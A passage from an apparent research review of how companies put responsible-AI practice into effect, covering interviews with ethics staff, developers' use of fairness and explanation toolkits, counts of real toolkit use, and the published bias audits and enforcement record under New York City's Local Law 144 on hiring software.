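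Many of those interviewed admitted they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. They may have missed cases where a team quietly took their advice, or credited themselves with changes that would have happened anyway. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest checking this by counting how often a company approves a proposed update even though it exceeds the limit on a bias measure. A high count would be much stronger evidence than an interviewee's impression of being ignored.

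Both forms of decoupling that Horneber found across earlier studies also appear in these interviews. The director who never consulted the fairness staff is an example of policy-practice decoupling, if his company's policy was to have them advise on products. An example of means-ends decoupling is the company-wide blocklist that one firm introduced before publicly demonstrating its new products. The firm acted, but the list broke other systems and didn't fix the underlying faults.

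Horneber argues that AI practitioners can promote responsible AI but can also inhibit it by acting as "custodians" of existing ways of working. Interviews with ethics staff give only one side of their disagreements with product managers, so it helps to interview the managers who, according to the staff, made the decisions.

### Who can stop a launch

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management and related roles. Product managers' colleagues tend to see them as gatekeepers who decide whether to release a product, but the product managers described themselves as guardrails who uphold standards that senior managers have set. Some assumed that another team was dealing with ethics. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he used.

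Interviews are good at finding companies that have a review policy but nobody who considers it their job to say no. The ethics staff may think the product manager decides, while the product manager thinks the executives do and the executives assume that the ethics staff would have spoken up. The organisation chart would still look sound, so researchers need to ask people at each level the same question to find the gap.

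The product managers may also be understating their power, since this helps them avoid blame. A researcher could check by asking which launch the company last delayed on ethical grounds and who delayed it.

Formal review gives staff more influence, but not necessarily a veto. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described compulsory assessments that sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study started with optional reviews and later made them compulsory, which let reviewers require essential changes before release. But an applied scientist at a company with well-defined procedures recalled being told that a major product would ship in three months, whatever the ethics team found.

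Disputes could also end in compromise. In one, the ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it regarded the feature as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. A record of only whether the launch went ahead would not show that the ethics team had changed the product.

In Smith and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents had tested for fairness or bias, 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 20% had taken none of the eight steps listed. Delaying a launch was not on the list, so the survey didn't measure how often anyone did it. Only about half the respondents were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing.

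Survey respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight steps. The difference was largest for adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues describe such testing as about 14 times more likely where there was a policy, but their figure is an odds ratio. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 42% of people with one did, or roughly 8.5 times the share.

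That is still a large difference, but it doesn't show that writing a policy leads to testing. A company that already tests its systems may be more likely to write a policy, and the same person reported both the policy and the testing. Clear incentives were associated with audits and bias testing, but not reliably with privacy precautions or transparency measures. Smith and colleagues think this is because one person can take the smaller privacy and transparency steps, whereas an audit needs staff and money that somebody senior has to approve.

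Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the interview invitation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually interested in responsible AI. If so, the typical product manager may feel even less responsible for ethics than the ones interviewed.

### More ethics jobs, and continual reorganisation

Technology companies now do more than publish principles. Deng and colleagues found that studies up to 2022 mostly described individual advocates improvising, while studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, established fairness tests and mandatory checklists. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

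Part of the change may come from whom researchers can interview. As companies create ethics jobs, researchers can interview more people who hold them, and these people naturally describe formal processes. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, in a study that Deng and colleagues include in their review. The practitioners also thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, although this was their own impression.

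More than 120 of the 161 studies nonetheless mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. This figure counts papers published over six years, not companies, and many of the papers draw on interviews with similar people. But the complaint persists in studies from 2024 and 2025, after the new jobs appeared. Review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority or a place in the development process. Bromley and Powell predicted roughly this combination of more jobs and the same complaint.

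Reorganisations have continued. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability inclusion in AI product teams, a manager found an accessibility expert to help her team, then lost the contact through a reorganisation and layoffs. An interviewee also said the company had broken up a responsibility team and set up "little mini versions" inside individual products. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs shortly before the study or after taking part. After one company laid off a senior ethics employee, a volunteer informally took over some of the work.

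Breaking up a central team is not evidence of decoupling on its own. Staff who sit with a product team can raise problems early, as many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted to do. But they may end up reporting to the manager whose launch they need to delay. An outsider judging a reorganisation should check whether the reviews continued and whether reviewers can still appeal to someone above that manager.

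Longer studies can follow such changes as they happen. Thuis and Levina (2025), in *Striving for Responsible AI*, spent three years studying a European telecommunications company that had appointed a governance officer, set up an ethical council and made its AI development platform a key part of its controls. They found that staff often did not use the platform as intended. A study of only the first month might have recorded the officer, the council and the platform but missed how staff used the platform.

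Almost none of this research measures what the AI systems did. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The ethics staff at one maker of hiring software might feel ignored, while those at a rival feel respected. The first company's software could still treat applicants more fairly if its lawyers had insisted on changes that the ethics staff never heard about. To find out which software is fairer, a researcher would have to compare the two systems' decisions on the same applications.

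## Studies of developers using fairness and explanation tools

Ethics staff can describe what happened after they reported a bias problem, but few of them watched a developer use a fairness tool. Some researchers have observed this directly, giving developers a dataset and a tool and recording what they did. This is a more reliable way to find where developers get stuck than an interview about last year's project. But the exercise has no launch deadline, so developers may take more care over fairness than they would at work.

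### First attempts with a fairness toolkit

A fairness toolkit is a code library for measuring and reducing bias. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues asked practitioners to build a model that would help teachers decide which students should get tutoring. The data covered about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. In an hour-long session, participants then explored Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to apply it while thinking aloud. Eleven people completed the study. The researchers had recruited people who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit, so participants were probably more interested in fairness than the average developer.

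Several developers made mistakes before they wrote any fairness code. Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered that other inputs might reveal the same information. A developer who deletes the sex column also loses the ability to compare results for boys and girls.

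The toolkits also influenced what participants tried to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a student's future grade. Both toolkits work better with models that sort people into categories, and five of the seven switched to that kind of model. The switch makes the fairness check easier but may make the model less useful. For example, a school with 50 tutoring places might want to know which students are furthest behind, and it can't work that out from predictions of only "pass" or "fail".

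Most participants then copied code straight from the toolkits' tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to reason about what a particular fairness measure or choice of sensitive attribute would imply. The time limit may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

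Only five of 31 survey respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. Of 24 respondents, 22 said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. This fits the prediction that companies use these features more when somebody asks about the results, although a stakeholder could be a manager or a regulator. The survey was small, and only 21 of the 71 people who started it finished.

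### Before and after a tutorial

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, tested whether toolkits change how developers work. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten, who had no practical experience of fairness methods, first described how they would build a model to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They then received a tutorial on one of the toolkits and planned a second model to predict who would make heavy use of medical services.

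The ten novices did not readily consider fairness in the first task. In the second task, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness measures against accuracy, and thought about how to reduce disparities. One said that a quick and easy check could reveal a problem they hadn't thought of.

This is good evidence that an introduction to a toolkit can change a developer's plans, but the toolkit may not have been the only cause. The interviewers also asked questions about harm, and one participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. A group that had the discussion without the toolkit would have helped to separate the two effects. Participants also talked through their plans, and the researchers supplied prepared code, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have finished the work.

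The concern about a checkbox culture in the title comes from how some participants used the measures. They computed every measure the toolkit offered without considering what it meant, then declared the model satisfactory once certain figures, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good. Six of the ten novices used the toolkit uncritically in this way, as did four of the nine participants with some fairness experience and two of the 11 with the most. Experience seems to help, though chance could explain the difference in groups this small.

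How people learn about fairness may also matter. Ten participants had learned about it by talking to researchers or working in interdisciplinary teams, and all ten judged their choices by the case at hand. Among those who had learned about fairness measures mainly through code, half looked at all the measures without reflecting on what they meant. People who seek out researchers may be more critical to begin with, so a company can't assume a workshop would have the same effect on everyone.

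Even a critical developer may be unable to act. Participants often said that they could point out a harm but that whoever requested the model would decide whether to deploy it. One worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to altering a model's outputs to make them fairer. That worry could lead an employer to buy a tool that measures bias but leave its automatic correction switched off.

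Balayn (2025) later reported in *Harmful Impacts of ML* that developers had no standard set of concerns or practices around harm. Two companies may therefore use the same toolkit quite differently.

### When the tutorial chooses the measure

AI Fairness 360 contains more than 70 bias measures. A developer who copies the tutorial uses its measure by default, and the choice of measure can decide whether a model passes.

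Suppose a developer copies code that compares selection rates and applies it to a tutoring model. The results for 100 girls and 100 boys are as follows:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Need tutoring | 20 | 40 |
| Selected by the model | 30 | 30 |
| Need tutoring and selected | 18 | 24 |

The model selects 30% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1, a perfect score. But it selects 18 of the 20 girls who need tutoring (90%) and only 24 of the 40 boys who need it (60%). Sixteen boys who need help don't get it, compared with two girls.

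*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) defines demographic parity as equal selection rates and equality of opportunity as equal chances among qualified people. In tutoring, the "qualified" people are those who need help, so equality of opportunity seems the better measure.

Suppose the developer notices the problem and adjusts the model so that it finds 36 of the 40 boys, or 90%. If the model still selects the same six boys who don't need tutoring, it selects 42 boys and 30 girls in total. The impact ratio for girls falls to 30/42, or 0.71, and the copied test fails. A colleague who saw only that test might undo the improvement.

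A ready-made report can hide this choice from everyone else. A scorecard for the original tutoring model could show two equal bars for selection rates without mentioning the 16 boys. A manager who doesn't know a second measure exists has no reason to ask for it.

Yet reports may also get a manager's attention. Six of the 11 participants in the study by Deng and colleagues commented on how useful Fairlearn's charts were, and some thought managers would need visualisations before adopting a toolkit. One participant had felt uneasy because they couldn't see what the toolkit was doing to the data, and relaxed as soon as the charts appeared. The charts made the work easier to follow, but could not show whether the measure suited the problem.

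Many buyers never reach the point of choosing a fairness measure. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight AutoML tools, which build models automatically for people with little technical training. Few of the tools displayed alerts or charts of group fairness measures, and users of the tools that required coding often had to find an external library. Narayanan simulated a non-expert's use of the tools and did not observe real customers, but a personnel manager is unlikely to look for a fairness measure that the software doesn't display or mention.

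More prominent features would not solve the problem by themselves. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out that general-purpose toolkits and checklists can be too vague to use in a particular case. The tutoring model would pass a checklist with the question "Have you measured fairness?" The question "What share of the students who need help does the model find?" would expose its main fault, but somebody who understands tutoring has to write it.

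### Misplaced trust in explanation charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanation tools help data scientists notice faults. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant received either SHAP, an open-source library for feature attribution, or a tool that displayed a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM is simple enough for a chart to show the effect of each input separately.

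The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset. The model therefore learned to associate age 38 with a high income, and its charts showed a spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. Another noticed the spike and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

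Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems built into the exercise, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available, so developers might trust an explanation tool from a major cloud platform even more readily.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half, chosen at random, saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they paid some attention to the charts. But they rated the model as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, only 18% gave the model a low rating for deployment, and 14% were neutral.

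The survey asked about a hypothetical deployment, and some participants may have relied on the model's accuracy of about 90% instead of the charts. That would be reasonable if the accuracy figure could be trusted, but a model can score well and still be wrong about new people when its training and test data share a fault. Explanation tools are supposed to help people catch such faults. The result suggests that companies should be wary of counting opened explanations as evidence of oversight, because a person can look at a chart, lose confidence in the model, and approve it anyway.

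Participants who saw the GAM charts also read them more accurately and found them less mentally demanding than those who used SHAP. To get this benefit, a company would have to use a GAM, which is a simpler kind of model. But on the census data, the GAM was about as accurate as the more complex model that SHAP explained.

People outside data science may find attributions even harder to understand. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes an attempt to add SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to a web application that classified computer code by whether it contained machine learning. The application highlighted the words that influenced each classification, but the paper found that users struggled to understand the explanations overall.

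### Who receives the explanations

A company may promise to make its AI transparent to the people it affects, but show the explanations only to its own engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. It found that explanations usually went only to engineers, who mostly used them to check and debug models before release.

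The study lists eight examples of explanations in use. Engineers received them in five cases, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None went to the people affected by the decisions. One healthcare organisation generated counterfactuals for a model about access to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, but these also went to engineers.

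Organisations had practical reasons for keeping explanations internal. The explanations sometimes reflected accidental patterns in the data and contradicted what experts knew. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, some methods were too slow to give an immediate answer, and some explanations could reveal private information about the people in the training data. One research scientist said senior staff had pushed hard for explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that explainability sometimes became just a checkbox.

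If a company promised explanations to applicants but gives them only to engineers, that is decoupling. An engineer who notices a spurious pattern and fixes it may still help more applicants than a letter of explanation would, but the interviews don't show how often engineers fixed what they found. The interviews are also several years old, and many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice, so these organisations may have used explanations more than most.

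Company policy may not determine who uses explanations or how. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites 22 interviews by the researcher Cools at the BBC. The BBC's policies and AI principles formally included explainability, but teams interpreted and applied it differently.

### Counting real use

The popularity figures that make fairness tools look widely used are poor measures of actual use. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists AI Fairness 360 with 2,641 stars and 884 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub, up from 1,600 stars and 514 forks when Deng and colleagues wrote in 2022. A star is little more than a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that its owner may never run. Download counts are also unreliable, because an automated system may download a library every time it tests a program.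 One team can therefore account for thousands of downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy may account for one.

Researchers can learn more by reading the code. Das and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidates, only 204 actually used one, and only 60 of those (about 3% of the candidates) were for real-world purposes. Most of the other 144 were for learning.

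Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, applied a stricter filter that reduced 1,096 candidates to 20 practical machine-learning projects, then traced how each project's fairness code changed over time. Developers usually added code to measure bias early and rarely modified it afterwards. Code to reduce bias was uncommon, tended to arrive later, and didn't last long.

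That pattern has several possible explanations besides developers measuring bias and doing nothing about it. Code that nobody edits can still run every day. The checks may have shown no disparity, so the developers had nothing to correct. Or the developers may have responded to a bad result by collecting better data, which would not show up as bias-reduction code. To rule these out, a researcher would need the results of the checks as well as the code.

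Some projects went beyond measurement and used a toolkit to change a model. Das and colleagues found 13 types of bias-reduction method in the real-world projects, and their use grew over time. The most common approach added a fairness constraint during training. This limits how far the model's results may differ between groups, so it can produce a different model. The code can't show whether anyone used the resulting model to make decisions about people.

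The libraries' discussion pages suggest some reasons why more developers don't get this far. In 4,212 posts, users reported bugs and installation problems, asked which method to choose, and often didn't know how to check the result of applying one. Support can also disappear. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) found 50 fairness-tool projects on GitHub and reports that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years. This matters more now that Amazon and Google are directing customers towards open-source libraries.

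Surveys can supplement public code, which leaves out most of what companies do. But in a survey like the one by Smith and colleagues, someone who ran one test two years ago could give the same answer as someone who tests every week, and people who care about fairness may be more likely to respond. A more useful measure would be the share of deployed models for which someone had run a fairness check in the past three months and opened the result. Cloud vendors may be able to calculate this for features that run on their own servers.

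### Language models and coding agents

Most of this research concerns models that score people or sort them into categories. To apply a fairness toolkit to a language model that summarises job applications, an employer also has to decide what makes one summary more favourable than another. If a toolkit offers a ready-made test of how positive the wording is, a developer in a hurry might accept it, much as participants in the tutoring study changed their models to suit the toolkits. But two summaries can sound equally positive even if one omits the applicant's management experience.

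Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's instructions, could make fairness checks easier to run while making it harder to notice what they measure. The participants who copied a tutorial could at least see the name of the measure, whereas a developer who asks an agent to "add a fairness test" may see only that the model passed. Researchers could repeat the tutoring exercise with such agents and record how often developers ask which measure the agent chose.

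### Where the chain breaks most often

The most common failure among people who run these tools seems to be not acting on the result. The survey by Kaur and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because the researchers knew that the model had faults and that many of the charts were nonsense, yet most participants still thought the model was ready. The scarcity of bias-reduction code in public projects is weaker evidence, because the measures may have shown no bias to correct.

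Among all companies that have a bundled feature, failure to run it is probably more common than failure to act on its results. Developers in these studies were given a tool and told to use it, whereas a company's developers may have neither a process nor a reason to start. Suppose 100 companies receive a fairness feature, 30 run it, and six of those act on a bad result. Seventy never run it, and 24 of the 30 that do, or 80%, fail to act. A vendor could make the feature run automatically for the other 70, but most of them still wouldn't act on a bad result if they behaved like the first 30.

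Much less is known about whether acting on a tool's results changes decisions. None of these studies tracked a corrected model after deployment and compared its treatment of real applicants with the old model's. A developer might reduce a disparity in the test data, but it could return when different people apply or when recruiters overrule the rankings.

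## Published bias audits under New York City's hiring law

Most of developers' fairness results stay inside their companies, but New York City's hiring law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, makes some of them public. Since enforcement began on 5 July 2023, employers that use software to screen applicants for jobs in the city have had to publish figures on how it treats men, women and people of different races. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial software before.

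### Who needs an audit and what they publish

The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to choose among job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

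The employer must make sure an audit takes place, although the vendor can arrange it, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the department doesn't approve auditors, and the company that commissions an audit can choose and pay the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. The employer in the opening case couldn't publish its monthly report as the audit, because the vendor's software produces it, but it could give an independent auditor the hiring records behind the report.

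For software that selects people, the summary gives each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, broken down by sex, by race and by the two combined. For software that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. But as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 15 men and five women. The published impact ratio would be 1, even though women got interviews at a third of the rate of men.

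The law doesn't forbid any impact ratio, however low. The department says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results of a bias ...". The city's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that audit, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The rule doesn't specify what the employer should do about it.

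Under Local Law 144, employers risk fines only for a missing audit, summary or notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Other laws still ban discrimination, and a low impact ratio could encourage someone to sue.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees that they use AI. A discriminatory result alone does not violate New York's Local Law 144, which requires employers only to measure and disclose it.

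### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers published anything at first. With help from lawyers and auditors, Fleischer-Black had found five companies' audit results by September 2023 (*NYC AI Audit Law*). A few months later, Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, look for disclosures by 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

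Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rule, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. The first gives the software's score 50% of the weight and splits the rest between experience and references. The second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, but an applicant can't tell which employer that is.

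Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can't call a missing disclosure a violation because they can't tell whether the law applied. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software. It may use some but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit and withheld the result on its lawyers' advice, or posted it where the students didn't look.

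The true compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If all of them did, the 18 compliant employers would put the rate at about 5%. If 300 of the other 373 used no covered tools, the rate would be 18 out of 91, or about 20%. If none of the 373 used covered tools, it would be 100%.

Later figures have the same problem. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But some of that software may only store applications, and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York.

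The exemption also makes decoupling possible. An employer could adopt a policy that the software's score counts for less than experience, while its recruiters still interview from the top of the software's ranking. Based on its written policy, the employer would need no audit. An inspector would have to compare the rankings with the interview lists, which the employer doesn't publish, to check whether recruiters follow the policy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and others showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. Christine Oliver calls this kind of influence manipulation.

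An employer with a poor result has a financial reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Published results could therefore be better than unpublished ones. Suppose 100 employers have an audit and 40 get a poor result, meaning a ratio below 0.8. If a quarter of the 60 employers with good results publish them, but only one in 20 of those with poor results does, the public sees 15 good results and two poor ones. In that case, 88% of published results are good, compared with 60% of all results.

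### What the 116 audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so the work took hundreds of hours. Some employers had also overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The final collection had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of position.

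Some of these audits did not measure how the tool treated real applicants. The city lets auditors use "test data" when they have too few real records for a statistically significant result, and it sets no standards for what the test data should contain. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. If the function ignores sex and race, every group will tend to score about the same, whatever the real software does. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

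An employer that doesn't ask applicants for their race or sex has no real records to analyse, and the department's guidance forbids the auditor to infer either. The ban prevents errors such as misjudging someone's race from their surname, but it also means that such an employer's audit may be based on test data instead.

Readers may learn little about an employer even from the 75% of reports that used real records, because the city allows auditors to pool data from several employers. Suppose a large employer's software selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small employer's selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women at the small employer is 0.5. The pooled records show 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women selected, so both employers can post a ratio of 0.95.

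Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include figures from the same analyses. The consulting firm DCI conducted all the audits with such duplicates. Pooling data from several employers is legal and could explain the duplicates, but a reader of one company's audit often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that company.

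Some vendors and auditors nonetheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. The scenario experiments by Kaiser and colleagues suggest that such statements could make people less willing to believe an applicant who complains of discrimination.

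### Counting ratios and counting audits

The two studies seem to disagree about how often the tools fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports, in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

Both can be true, because one audit contains many ratios. The city's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that screens CVs, with two ratios for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. Twenty-two of the 23 ratios (96%) are above 0.8. The exception is the ratio for Native American women, at 0.79, which puts the audit as a whole among the 53%.

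If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did:

$$1 - 0.96^{23} \approx 0.61$$

Real ratios aren't independent, since a tool that disadvantages Asian applicants is likely to have low ratios for both Asian men and Asian women. When low ratios cluster like this, fewer audits contain one. The studies also covered different periods, and the later one had far more audits. Still, the calculation shows that the studies could have found 96% and 53% even if the tools hadn't got worse between them.

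Neither percentage is a good measure of discrimination. The low ratio in the sample audit is based on 17 Native American women, seven of whom the tool selected. If the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. An auditor could also have left the ratio out, because the rule allows this for any group under 2% of the data. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion, but the audit would contain no ratio below 0.8.

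Gerchick and colleagues also counted the results for sex, race and their combinations as separate sets. Of these sets, 23% included a ratio below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The others had no clear pattern, as one would expect if some of the low ratios were due to chance in small groups.

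### What missing data could hide

More seriously, 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only their number.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. If the tool selected $s$ of the group's $n$ known applicants, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, the limits are:

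$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of the most selected group. The audit reports a ratio of 0.8 for women, which just passes the four-fifths rule. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2, making women the most selected group.

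These are extreme cases, and a little more information narrows the range, as the two examples in the table show. Both keep the top group's rate at 50%, as in the original calculation, although some of the unknown applicants might belong to that group and change its rate.

| What the auditor knows about the 50 applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| 25 of them are women | 0.64 | 1.04 |
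| The tool selected 20 of them | 0.62 | 1.00 |

An auditor can easily get the information in the last row, because the employer knows whom its software selected even if it doesn't know their sex. The city does not require auditors to publish selection rates for people whose demographic data is missing, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it.

Across the published audits with enough information for the calculation, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption about applicants with missing data. This fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Both figures estimate the share of reported ratios for which a result below 0.8 can't be ruled out, not the share of tools that discriminate.

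### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had examined bias audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

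According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these included doubts about auditors' independence, the data and methods they used, and where companies had posted the results. They write for DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied and offers employers help with the law. DCI benefits if employers expect strict enforcement, so its forecasts of tougher action deserve some scepticism. Law firms that advise employers have a similar interest.

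The 17 problems were potential violations, and one company may have had several. More importantly, the 32 companies came from research on employers that had published audits. These companies had at least tried to comply, so the comparison can't show how many employers broke the law by publishing nothing. It does show that the department missed problems even in public documents.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and the complaint system didn't work well. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, much as Soltes tested corporate hotlines, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that this was nine of 12 calls, and that there were two real complaints over the two years. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

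Even a working helpline would receive few complaints, because the applicants with the best grounds for complaint are the least able to make one. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but a rejected applicant who never received a notice may not know that a tool was used.

The city had given a different account in June 2025, six months before the Comptroller's report. The department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed.

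In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given null compliance, it was unlikely to see much without investigating. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But, citing limited resources, it declined to study why people rarely complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could do so.

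The department has since become generally more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In February 2026, DCWP (2026) announced it was sending compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies, but that campaign targeted agencies that exploit job seekers and doesn't appear to concern hiring software. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly reported fine under Local Law 144.

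### Whether employers changed or dropped their tools

A defender of the law could argue that it changes how employers hire in ways researchers can't see, because they would find only a good audit or none at all. An employer might commission an audit, see a ratio of 0.5 and stop using the software before publishing anything. Another might ask the vendor for a fairer model and publish only the better result. A third might tell its recruiters to rely less on the scores, so that the law would no longer cover the software.

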